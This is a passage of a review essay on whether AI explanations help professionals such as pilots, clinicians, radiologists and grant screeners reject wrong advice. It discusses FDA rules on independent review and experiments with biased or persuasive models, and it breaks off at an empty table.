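Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an aid that was sometimes wrong in a simplified ship-collision task. In one experiment, they told some participants beforehand which features of the situation the aid used. These participants followed its recommendations more and performed better. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. An explanation given in training takes no time during an encounter, so this approach is attractive for urgent decisions. But performance improved because participants complied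 more, so the result is not evidence that they rejected more of the wrong advice.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a US Army experiment with 24 pilots who had flown about 2,600 hours on average. The pilots tracked a target, watched warning lights, answered radio calls and managed fuel, all at once. When a program predicted that they had too much to do, it either took over one of these tasks or suggested doing so and let them decide.

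Compared with a plainer display, one that explained the program's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. They did best when the display was plain and the program asked before taking over. The experiment compared displays and ways of handing over control, but did not test how well the aviators rejected bad suggestions. The task was also much simpler than flying an aircraft, so they could use little of what they knew. Still, the extra information competed for their attention despite their experience.

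### What experience changes

*Novices as models of expert operators*, which summarises research at the US nuclear regulator's test facility, finds that suitably designed tasks placed comparable mental demands on students and expert operators. It concludes that tests with students can help identify safety problems related to workload. That conclusion doesn't extend to catching errors, which depends on what the person already knows.

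An officer who knows how far a ship travels before it responds to the rudder can see that a proposed turn comes too late, even if the explanation is persuasive. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that highlighted words helped people only when they could recognise the right answer. But even an expert officer needs another source, such as a separate radar or a radio call, to discover that the program has the wrong position for a ship hidden in fog.

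Professional habits can help in a similar way. A navigator who always compares the radar with the view from the bridge may catch an error without suspecting the program. But the habit may weaken after hundreds of voyages on which the program was right, because each check seems less likely to find anything.

Professionals also have to answer for their decisions, which gives them more reason to avoid mistakes and should make checking more worthwhile. But it could also make agreeing safer for the officer personally, because a collision after overriding the program may be harder to defend than one after following it. Simulators reproduce this pressure only partly, because officers don't risk losing their licences in them.

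## Hospital diagnosis: the American rule on independent review and a trial of explanations

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which can include programs that suggest a diagnosis or a drug. In 2016, Congress exempted some of these programs, partly on the condition that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. The European AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in addition to its other requirements, but under the American rule, the clinician's ability to review the advice helps determine whether the software is regulated as a device at all. It therefore matters a great deal whether that review catches errors.

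### The four conditions

The exemption is in the U.S. Code, under *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*. Software must meet all four of its conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
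3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software to decide about a patient.

The FDA calls these conditions Criteria 1 to 4 in its current guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that advises patients or their families fails Criterion 3. A program that looks for pneumonia in an X-ray fails Criterion 1, however good its explanations are. Most of the experiments described below used programs of this kind, so they test the idea behind the rule rather than software that could qualify for the exemption.

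Even a program that meets all four conditions can lose the exemption if the government finds it reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. The government must first publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comments. It must also consider whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the program's advice.

### What a clinician should be able to review

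The guidance is not binding, and a company can satisfy Criterion 4 in other ways. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, list the information the program needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested it. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients and where the program performs poorly. For each patient, the output should also give relevant details and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

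One of the FDA's examples is a program that applies published practice guidelines to list treatments for kidney failure. It qualifies if, among other things, it names the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates any missing information. The doctor can then compare the patient's details with the guidelines, much as participants in the maze experiments could compare a route with the walls.

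Another example is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram, using the written report and the patient's records. It fails Criterion 4, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, because clinicians can't see exactly what information it used, which variables influenced the recommendation, or whether the developers tested it on separate data.

Much of the information the FDA asks for describes the program in general and would be the same for every patient. Details about the individual patient are more likely to expose a mistake. Suppose a program recommends the standard dose of an antibiotic because the patient's kidneys are working normally. If the display shows that the kidney test is six days old, a doctor who knows that the patient became much sicker yesterday has a reason to order a new test. An explanation that said only "standard dose recommended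 because kidney function is normal" would not have revealed that the test was old.

The FDA does not ask companies to show that clinicians reject wrong recommendations. It says only that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their product meets Criterion 4. A company could therefore provide everything on the list and qualify without measuring how many errors its users catch.

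### Decisions that cannot wait

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet Criterion 4, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, since people cannot adequately consider other information. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it uses only ordinary medical records.

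The FDA also gives an example in which only the urgency changes. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted an event within the next 24 hours, it would remain a focus of the agency's oversight. Both versions could give the same reasons, and a doctor could read them within a day. The FDA apparently considers how urgently someone must act as well as how long the explanation takes to read.

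This approach implies that an explanation can't be the safeguard when there is no time to review it. Software for urgent decisions therefore loses its exemption and has to meet the applicable device requirements, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. The American rule is stricter in this respect than EASA's guidance, which allows the explanation to come afterwards.

### What changed in 2026

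The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The 2022 guidance had considered urgency mainly under Criterion 3. The 6 January version moved it to Criterion 4, although the National Law Review pointed out that at least one reference remained under Criterion 3. The corrected version removed such references from the discussion of Criterion 3, but it still lists several examples of urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

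The move may give very little to companies that make software for critical, time-sensitive tasks, because one passage of the guidance states without qualification that such software does not meet Criterion 4. Another passage calls urgency a factor in a broader judgement, and Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* describes the move as giving companies more flexibility for that reason.

Other changes are more lenient. Previously, exempt software had to offer a list of options. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* notes that the agency also dropped its statement that the exemption excludes risk scores. The description of how a program works can now be a summary, with detail suited to the user and the setting.

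A shorter summary may be easier to use, and the FDA rightly warns against overloading clinicians with information. But the policy on single recommendations could make checking harder, because with a list the doctor at least sees the alternatives. The policy also depends on the program being right that only one option is appropriate, which is what the doctor needs to check.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. That consultation did not change the rule on independent review.

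### A trial with deliberately biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each worked through up to nine written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or removing enough carbon dioxide. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause.

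Two cases had no AI advice and served as the baseline. Six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with explanations, which were saliency maps of the X-rays.

One of the biased models predicted a high chance of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university. The maps given to explain the model's predictions highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age, so they contained evidence of the fault.

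Without AI, participants' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The advice changed their accuracy as follows:

| Advice | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

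With the biased models, participants who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may have had no effect or even slightly reduced accuracy. At best, they recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased advice, so the trial rules out a full recovery but not a useful partial one.

The estimated benefit of explanations was 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.3 points with the biased models, so the trial also doesn't show that explanations helped with good advice and failed with bad advice. It provides no strong evidence that either benefit is real, but it clearly shows that bad advice did far more harm than explanations could undo.

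By these estimates, the standard model without explanations adds 2.9 points and biased models take away 11.3, so the advice is harmful on average once more than about 20% of it is biased (2.9/(2.9 + 11.3)). With explanations, the threshold is about 33% (4.4/(4.4 + 9.1)). These thresholds are very uncertain, but they suggest that keeping bad models out of hospitals matters more than explaining their output.

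The trial measured diagnostic accuracy, not the share of wrong advice that participants rejected. Each participant also saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A doctor who saw the same program repeatedly diagnose pneumonia in 85-year-olds might eventually become suspicious, with or without the maps.

### Why clinicians may miss the signal

Sarah Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Someone glancing at a coloured patch on a saliency map could easily mistake it for the location of the disease. In a chest X-ray, the ribs lie over the lungs, so a patch on a rib may look like a patch on the lung behind it.

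A clinician who notices that the model is using bone still has to work out why. Low bone density suggests old age, and the model may have learned to associate old age with pneumonia. The map does not show this. Researchers who built the bias into the model know to look for it, but a doctor treating a breathless patient has no particular reason to think about bone density.

Saliency maps can also encourage people to supply a good reason for the model's recommendation themselves. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a dermatologist looking at a highlighted part of a mole. If that area contains a suspicious feature, the dermatologist will assume the model used it. But the model may have used something else there, such as a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark that often appears in photographs of cancer.

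A clinician who fully understands the map learns only that the model used a bad reason. The 85-year-old may still have pneumonia, just as the occupation predictions in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment could be right for a bad reason. The clinician has to return to the symptoms and test results, and participants who used only these were 73% accurate. Even a perfect warning about the bias would therefore have brought participants' accuracy back only to about 73%.

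According to McKnight's Senior Living, Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians "may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI". That conclusion is fair for saliency maps in a short set of written cases. It would be too strong if applied to every form of explanation, particularly one that stated in words that the patient's age had driven the prediction.

### When good explanations accompany bad advice

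Written explanations can cause a different problem. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to check an AI's findings on chest X-rays. All had training in reading X-rays, but the study did not target specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 images, and the AI's finding was right for 70% of them. The finding appeared alone for 20 images, with a saliency map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. A model trained on real radiology reports wrote the explanations.

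Three expert radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. The rating concerned accuracy about the X-ray, not faithfulness to the model. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half and named the four combinations:

| | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Convincing | Confusing |
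| **Advice is wrong** | Misleading | Revealing |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and gave poor explanations. Participants who saw these explanations caught the mistake more often than those who did not. In another case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and these explanations led participants to agree with the AI.

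Across all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. When the advice was wrong, however, people who saw only a written reason were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both kinds of explanation, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the map. If the written reason was one of the more correct ones, they were about 10% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than people with no explanation. Participants accepted the AI's finding 67.3% of the time with only a written reason, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. Agreeing more often helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor.

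The combined display did best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. The paper gives its advantage over no explanation as 6.3 points in one place and 4.3 in another. When the two did not match, saliency maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points, and the combined display probably reduced it too. A hospital can't select only the helpful combinations, because it would have to know which advice was wrong. Wrong advice generally came with much less correct explanations, which is encouraging. But if a model improved at describing X-rays and not at diagnosis, its remaining errors could become harder to catch.

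Explanations also slowed people down, from an average of 36.0 seconds per image without one to 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with a written reason and 43.1 with both. People liked the written reasons best and the maps least, and they thought the AI with maps was less accurate, although all four versions were equally accurate. As in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people's preferences poorly predicted which explanations helped them catch errors.

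Saliency maps have also added little in other careful studies. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which AI advice raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding maps raised it only to 88.5%. Of the changes that the surgeons made to their decisions because of the maps, 31% were wrong.

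### Doses with no agreed right answer

Doctors treating sepsis in intensive care must decide how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give, and experts disagree about the best doses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 patient cases each, the first four for practice. In the other 12, the doctors saw the patient's data alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestion with an explanation.

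The AI's suggestions changed the doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not change them further. With the suggestion alone, fluid doses differed from those of doctors without advice by an average of 90 millilitres an hour; with the explanation added, they differed by 85. For the vasopressor, the average difference was the same with and without the explanation. Decisions took 79 seconds with the suggestion alone and 83 with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

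These results show that the AI influenced doctors, but not whether explanations helped them catch its errors. There was no agreed right dose, so Nagendran and colleagues could not tell whether a doctor who followed the AI had accepted good or bad advice. The doctors' opinions of the explanations did not help answer the question either, because those who rated them as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely.

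The explanation may have made so little difference partly because of its content. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests doses according to the group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A doctor could learn from this why the AI had put the patient in that group, but not why the suggested dose suited the group. Some doctors also said that the listed measurements made little physiological sense. The AI could have been wrong, or it could have found a pattern that doctors do not normally use, and doctors could not tell which from the list.

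Nagendran and colleagues also cite studies of decisions that had a right answer. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another, explanations did not stop deliberately poor recommendations about antidepressants from misleading clinicians.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Explanations may work better if they use concepts that doctors already use. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues built a system that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. They trained it to recognise the features that dermatologists look for, so it can name a feature as well as mark where it is. A dermatologist can then check the image for that feature, which is more definite than guessing why a patch is red. In the study, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more than they did a conventional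 AI, but neither result shows that they caught more errors.

In the later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images with plain AI advice and then the same images with explanations. They also tracked where the dermatologists looked. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles identified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain of 2.8 percentage points is statistically significant but amounts to roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

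All the dermatologists saw the images with plain advice first and with explanations second, so some of the gain could come from seeing the images again. Showing half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have separated the two effects. Balanced accuracy also doesn't distinguish accepting right advice from rejecting wrong advice.

Eye tracking showed that doctors fixed their eyes on more points when they disagreed with the system and when the lesion was complex, which Chanda and colleagues interpret as greater mental effort. Disagreeing with the system requires the doctor to have some view of the case, so this fits the earlier findings that people catch errors more easily when they can recognise the right answer.

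### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam have argued that medicine should rely on validation instead of explanations. As Chanda and colleagues summarised the argument in 2024, thorough testing can address doubts about a model's reliability without the problems that explanations introduce. Internal validation tests the model on new patients from the same source as its training data, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

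The dermatology system shows why external tests matter. The 2025 version had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its internal test images but only 76.9% on external ones. A hospital that saw only the internal result would have overestimated the system's accuracy, and no explanation of how it assessed a single mole would have corrected that.

Validation could also have exposed the age bias in Jabbour and colleagues' trial. Suppose a hospital tests a similar model on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are 80 or older and 60 of those 200 have pneumonia. The model is right about every younger patient but diagnoses pneumonia in all 200 older ones. It is right about 860 patients, so its overall accuracy is 86%, but its accuracy among the older patients is only 30%. Anyone who examined the results by age would see the fault without having to interpret a map that highlights a patient's bones.

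The main reply is that validation gives an error rate but does not identify the patients for whom the model is wrong. A program that is right 95% of the time gives wrong advice for 50 in every 1,000 patients, and a doctor treating one of them needs to know that the advice is wrong. Chanda and colleagues agree that thorough validation is important but argue that doctors must assess the machine's suggestions case by case and therefore need explanations they can understand.

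Validation can also become out of date. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. The model could test well at a hospital where priests mostly visit the dying, then fail if the hospital began offering visits to everyone. Inspecting the model's reasons would reveal this weakness before the pattern changed.

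Developers and safety teams are in a better position to do that inspection than a doctor on a ward, because they can examine thousands of explanations together and notice that age or a priest's visit keeps appearing. Even then, the reasons may not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a checklist for evaluating explanations in clinical software, warns that the factors that contribute most to each may overlap.

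The reply is right that validation leaves a gap, but this does not show that explanations fill it. Jabbour and colleagues showed their maps alongside individual bad predictions, and accuracy still fell by about nine points. Information about the inputs, such as the date of a kidney test or a note that a laboratory result is missing, seems more likely to reveal an isolated error, because the doctor can check it against the patient.

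Validation can also help with individual patients if its results reach the doctor at the right moment. A warning that the program is usually wrong about patients over 80 would give a doctor treating an 85-year-old a clear reason to disregard its advice. But the warning would exist only if someone had tested that age group, and it would not help with a 50-year-old whose X-ray the program had misread.

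## Written reasons from language models: radiologists and proposal screeners

A saliency map shows which parts of an image the model gave weight to, but the doctor has to guess why. A language model can write out an argument, which the doctor can check line by line against the patient's case. This could make wrong advice easier to spot or more convincing. Researchers reached opposite conclusions in two experiments with GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

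### Radiologists and three kinds of advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients each. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average, typed each diagnosis in their own words and had no time limit.

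One group of 24 worked without AI. Another 24 saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with at most a brief comment, which mostly repeated the case. Thirty saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, and 23 saw a step-by-step argument leading to one diagnosis.

| Advice | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Doctors' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
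| Bare diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Doctors who saw the model's step-by-step reasons were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped doctors judge whether to follow the advice, and so identify and correct the model's mistakes.

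### Where the extra accuracy came from

The paper also reports how often doctors gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, which allows a direct test of that conclusion. When the diagnosis and the accompanying text were both wrong, doctors followed 30.4% of the diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% of the bare ones. In a few cases the bare diagnosis was wrong but the comment beside it was correct, and doctors followed 25.0% of those. Combining these figures according to the number of cases and doctors gives the following rates:

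| | Bare diagnosis | Step-by-step reasons | Ranked list (first diagnosis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 89% | 92% | 75% to 88% |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 72% | 70% | 20% to 37% |

The ranges for the list depend on whether the justification was correct.

Doctors therefore rejected wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the reasons, but they accepted more correct diagnoses when they saw the reasons. With the bare diagnosis, doctors accepted correct advice on 66.7% of all their cases (89% of the 75% on which GPT-4 was right). With step-by-step reasons, they accepted correct advice on 73.9% (92% of 80%). This 7.2-point increase accounts for the whole difference in accuracy between the two groups.

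About 4.5 of those points came from GPT-4 being right on one more case in 20 when it had to reason step by step. The other 2.7 came from doctors accepting correct diagnoses slightly more often. Writing out the reasoning seems to have helped the model more than it helped the doctors.

The experiment included too few errors to establish that the reasons failed to help doctors catch them. GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases with step-by-step reasons and five with the diagnosis alone, not all of them the same. Even if every decision were independent, the results would be compatible with reasons raising the rejection rate by 10 points or lowering it by 14.

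Spitzer and colleagues tried twice to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the better model. They first adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct in each case. Doctors who saw step-by-step reasons still did better than those who saw only the diagnosis (by 0.50 in log-odds, interval 0.09 to 0.91). This is the best evidence that the reasons themselves helped, but doctors could get the same result just by accepting more of the correct diagnoses.

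In the second, they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. Doctors were then 94.0% accurate with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without AI, and the reasons no longer had a significant effect. Doctors could hardly have scored so high unless GPT-4 was right on nearly all of these cases. The comparison therefore gives evidence that reasons added little when its advice was right, but almost no evidence about their effect when it was wrong.

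The quality of the reasoning also made little difference. When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, doctors followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasons were correct and 94.0% if they contained errors. Some doctors may have noticed a mistake in the reasoning but agreed with the diagnosis because they could see the disease in the scan. Still, if doctors were judging the advice mainly by its reasoning, errors should have made them less likely to accept it.

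The step-by-step arguments averaged 189 words and the bare diagnoses with their comments averaged 63, so at ordinary reading speed the arguments would take about half a minute longer to read. The paper's main text does not compare the groups' decision times, but it does adjust for decision time, along with the length of the advice and of the doctors' answers. This adjustment reduces the advantage of step-by-step arguments over the bare diagnosis from 7.2 points to 2.5.

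### Why a list of alternatives did not help

Doctors who saw a ranked list of diagnoses followed the first one 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases where this happened, the right diagnosis was second on the list. This is surprising because doctors routinely list several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, and until January 2026 the FDA expected software exempt from its device rules to offer a list of options.

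Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. That would explain why doctors missed a diagnosis not on the list, but not why they preferred the first option to the second. The order may have persuaded them. GPT-4 ranked the diagnoses by likelihood without calculating any probabilities, and a doctor could easily give the ranking more weight than it deserved.

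The first diagnosis on the list was also wrong more often than the other kinds of advice, so some of the difference may come from the particular cases. But the difference is large, so a list of alternatives looks like a poor safeguard if the software also shows which one it prefers.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funds social ventures through annual competitions. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes an experiment in the first round of its 2024 competition on health equity. The 228 screeners had to decide whether each of 48 proposals met a minimum standard. Of these screeners, 72 were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, and 156 came from a wider community and did not count as experts.

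The screeners worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it. Each person worked under two of these three conditions, on proposals chosen at random. Together they made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each.

This design isolates the effect of the reasons better than the radiology experiment did, because the recommendations were the same with and without the reasons. A recommendation could be wrong by passing a weak proposal or failing a good one, so a screener who rejected a good proposal because GPT-4 recommended failing it was accepting wrong advice.

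In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Heather Wright (2026) quotes the main finding of the paper's newest version, that recommendations alone "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance". The written explanations made screeners especially likely to follow a recommendation to fail a proposal, so they rejected substantially more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance.

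*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article from the technology firm Okoone, reports that the panel had four members. Screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without reasons, compared with 54% when they worked alone. The reasons also made screeners less likely to pass proposals that the panel would have turned down. Neither article gives the rates of wrongly passed and wrongly rejected proposals, so the size of the increase in wrong rejections is unclear.

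The lack of any improvement in quality is stronger evidence against giving reasons than it may seem. Suppose GPT-4 recommends failing 100 proposals and is right about 80 of them. Without reasons, screeners follow 70 of the recommendations, rejecting 56 weak proposals and 14 good ones. They also pass six good proposals against GPT-4's advice, so 62 of their decisions are correct.

Now suppose seeing reasons leads them to follow 80 recommendations. If their willingness to accept right and wrong advice rose equally, they would turn down 64 weak proposals and 16 good ones, and make 68 correct decisions. For the total to stay at 62, they would have to turn down 61 weak proposals and 19 good ones, catching only one of GPT-4's 20 mistakes instead of six. These numbers are invented, but they show that if an adviser is usually right, more agreement should improve decisions. If it doesn't, people have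 probably become worse at telling when the adviser is wrong.

According to Wright's article, Lane and colleagues attribute the lost corrections to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". They call such a correction a "productive override", meaning that a person recognises flawed advice and rightly rejects it.

### How the conclusions changed

The earlier version of the paper reported that screeners with either kind of AI advice were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, which depend on opinion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if they saw written reasons. The reasons made no clear difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

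Lane and colleagues concluded at the time that AI could make objective decisions more consistent, but that people should keep the main role in subjective ones. They also thought screeners needed skill in working with AI, separate from subject expertise. The question mark in their title, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, left open whether the written reasons helped.

The researchers tracked the screeners' mouse activity as a measure of effort. Screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria were more likely to override it, particularly when they also saw its reasons. The researchers interpreted this as increased scrutiny, which is possible, but screeners who already disagreed with the advice may have clicked more to find support for their own view. An override is also not necessarily correct.

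The next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reached a more critical conclusion. It reported that AI advice made screeners 19% more likely to agree with GPT-4, especially on rejections. Screeners who saw only the recommendation and those who also saw reasons both made better decisions than screeners without AI, but seeing the reasons brought no further improvement.

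According to Okoone's article, the newest version found that adding reasons cancelled the improvement from the bare recommendation. All the versions describe the same 48 proposals, so the change presumably comes from a different way of scoring or analysing the decisions. Both later versions found that reasons increased agreement without improving on bare recommendations, and this finding is fairly secure within the experiment. It is much less certain whether advice with reasons is better than no advice.

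### Why wrong reasons can persuade

Before language models, a detailed and fluent assessment of a proposal usually meant that someone had spent time on it. A language model can produce one in seconds for either verdict. Lane and colleagues explain in the first version that GPT-4 generates its recommendation and its reasons by the same process of predicting text, so the reasons are a plausible account, not a record of how it decided. Readers may still feel they understand the decision, which the newest version calls an "illusion of explanatory depth".

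Rejections may be especially easy to justify in this way. One serious fault is enough to fail a proposal, so a single well-written objection can seem conclusive, whereas no single strength shows that a proposal meets every requirement. Okoone's article gives two other explanations from the researchers: people give more weight to negative information than to positive, and turning something down feels safer when the outcome is uncertain.

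SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that in experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, participants caught 16.2% of the model's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. The researchers first titled their paper "The Persuasion Paradox". Their August 2026 revision has a more neutral title and reports that the differences in error catching between the four kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The gap could still be real, but it is weak evidence for a general rule that people should see probabilities instead of explanations.

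Experience with a later screening tool suggests that screeners who overrode the tool whenever they found a mistake in its reasons would often override a correct decision. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes an audit of 80 proposals that the tool had passed or failed. Staff agreed with 70 of the decisions. But in 53% of the cases where they agreed that a proposal should fail, they thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong.

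The tool's longer written rationales were better, and staff considered 63% of them clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, but MIT Solve decided it was not ready to use them as feedback. MIT Solve had staff review only the uncertain proposals, while the tool passed or failed the clearer ones itself. Staff rejected between 59% and 73% of the uncertain proposals, depending on the competition's subject.

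This arrangement saves work and avoids exposing staff to persuasive reasons for the clearest rejections. But nobody reads those proposals unless there is an audit, so a good proposal that the tool fails with high confidence will probably stay rejected. The audit found two proposals that the tool had failed and people had passed. On review, the tool was right about one, and staff thought the other would not have reached the semi-finals anyway.

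### Evidence next to the reasons

Written reasons may do less harm if readers can easily see the material behind them. *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking study from January 2026, tested this with 208 people recruited online. Each participant saw eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. Two documents it had used were available on the same screen.

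One group saw only the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Another also saw written reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons why the AI was more or less certain. Participants had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. Choosing more research counts here as rejecting the advice, although some may have chosen it only because they were unsure.

| | Verdict and certainty only | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
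|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong verdicts not used | 64% | 61% | 68% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used right and wrong verdicts could easily be due to chance. d′, calculated from the group averages, is about 1.0 in all three groups, so neither kind of reason made people noticeably better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Agreement bias, c, is −0.12 without reasons, −0.22 with reasons for the verdict and −0.05 with reasons for the certainty. If there is any effect, reasons for the verdict made people slightly more willing to accept it, and reasons for the certainty made them slightly less willing.

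People who saw reasons opened fewer of the documents but did not clearly catch fewer errors. Most of them still opened some, since only three of the 208 participants never opened any evidence. Several participants said they used the reasons as a summary, which may explain why people opened fewer documents. Others used the documents to check the argument, which makes a mistaken summary much easier to recognise, and one participant said that the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic.

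Participants would probably have used the evidence less if it had been less convenient. In earlier studies where the AI linked to external websites, only 10% to 28% of people followed the links. The task design also mattered. In early trials, which had no time limit and asked people to judge the claims themselves, they concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI. To keep participants from relying on the documents alone, the researchers added the five-minute limit and asked them whether to use the AI's verdict.

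The documents did not prevent every mistake either. The researchers had removed the sources' names so that familiar ones would not influence people, and some participants tried to judge reliability from the writing or the presence of statistics. Overall, people still used 36% of the wrong verdicts.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The two main experiments differ in almost everything except the model, and the fact-checking study falls somewhere between them.

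| | Radiologists | Proposal screeners | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
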